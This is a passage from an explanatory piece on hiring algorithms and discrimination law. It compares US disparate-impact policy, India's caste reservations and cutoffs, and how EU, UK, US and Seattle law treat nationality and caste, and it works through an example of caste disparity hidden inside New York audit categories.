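Even this correction carries some risk under current federal policy. In an interview for NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), Lucas said that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivated it even "in whole or in part". If an employer records that it adopted the exercise to help group B, officials might treat that record as evidence of discrimination. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination, which is hard to reconcile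 with Lucas's position. An employer would be safer if it could show that the exercise measures the ability to do the job better than a degree does, which is a good reason to adopt it whatever its effect on the ratio.

In India, by contrast, separate thresholds are an ordinary part of public hiring. The constitution allows the state to reserve government posts for disadvantaged groups. When the central government recruits nationally by open competition, it reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. Exam boards publish a separate cutoff for each category, and the constitution expressly permits lower qualifying marks for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The policy is politically contested, but an Indian agency that built these thresholds into its software would be applying the law, even though the same software would be illegal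 in an American agency.

### Groups that the law may not name

A difference between groups matters legally only if the law recognizes those groups. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for differences between people with and without Dutch nationality. The Race Equality Directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality, though such a gap can be evidence of a difference by ethnic origin, which the directive does cover. Britain includes nationality in its legal definition of race. Title VII covers national origin but not citizenship.

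India's constitution prohibits caste discrimination, but laws elsewhere rarely name caste. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023. California's governor vetoed a similar state bill that year, saying that existing law already covered such discrimination. In Britain, an appeal tribunal held in 2014 that caste can fall within ethnic origin, and the government later decided to rely on such rulings instead of adding caste to the Equality Act.

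A hiring tool can infer caste from a surname, a home village or a college, just as it can infer race from an address. New York's audit categories would count most applicants of Indian descent as Asian. If the tool shortlisted 60% of dominant-caste applicants and 20% of an equally large group of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, the audit would record a combined selection rate of 40%. If the highest rate for any other group were 45%, the published ratio would be 0.89, which is fairly close to parity.
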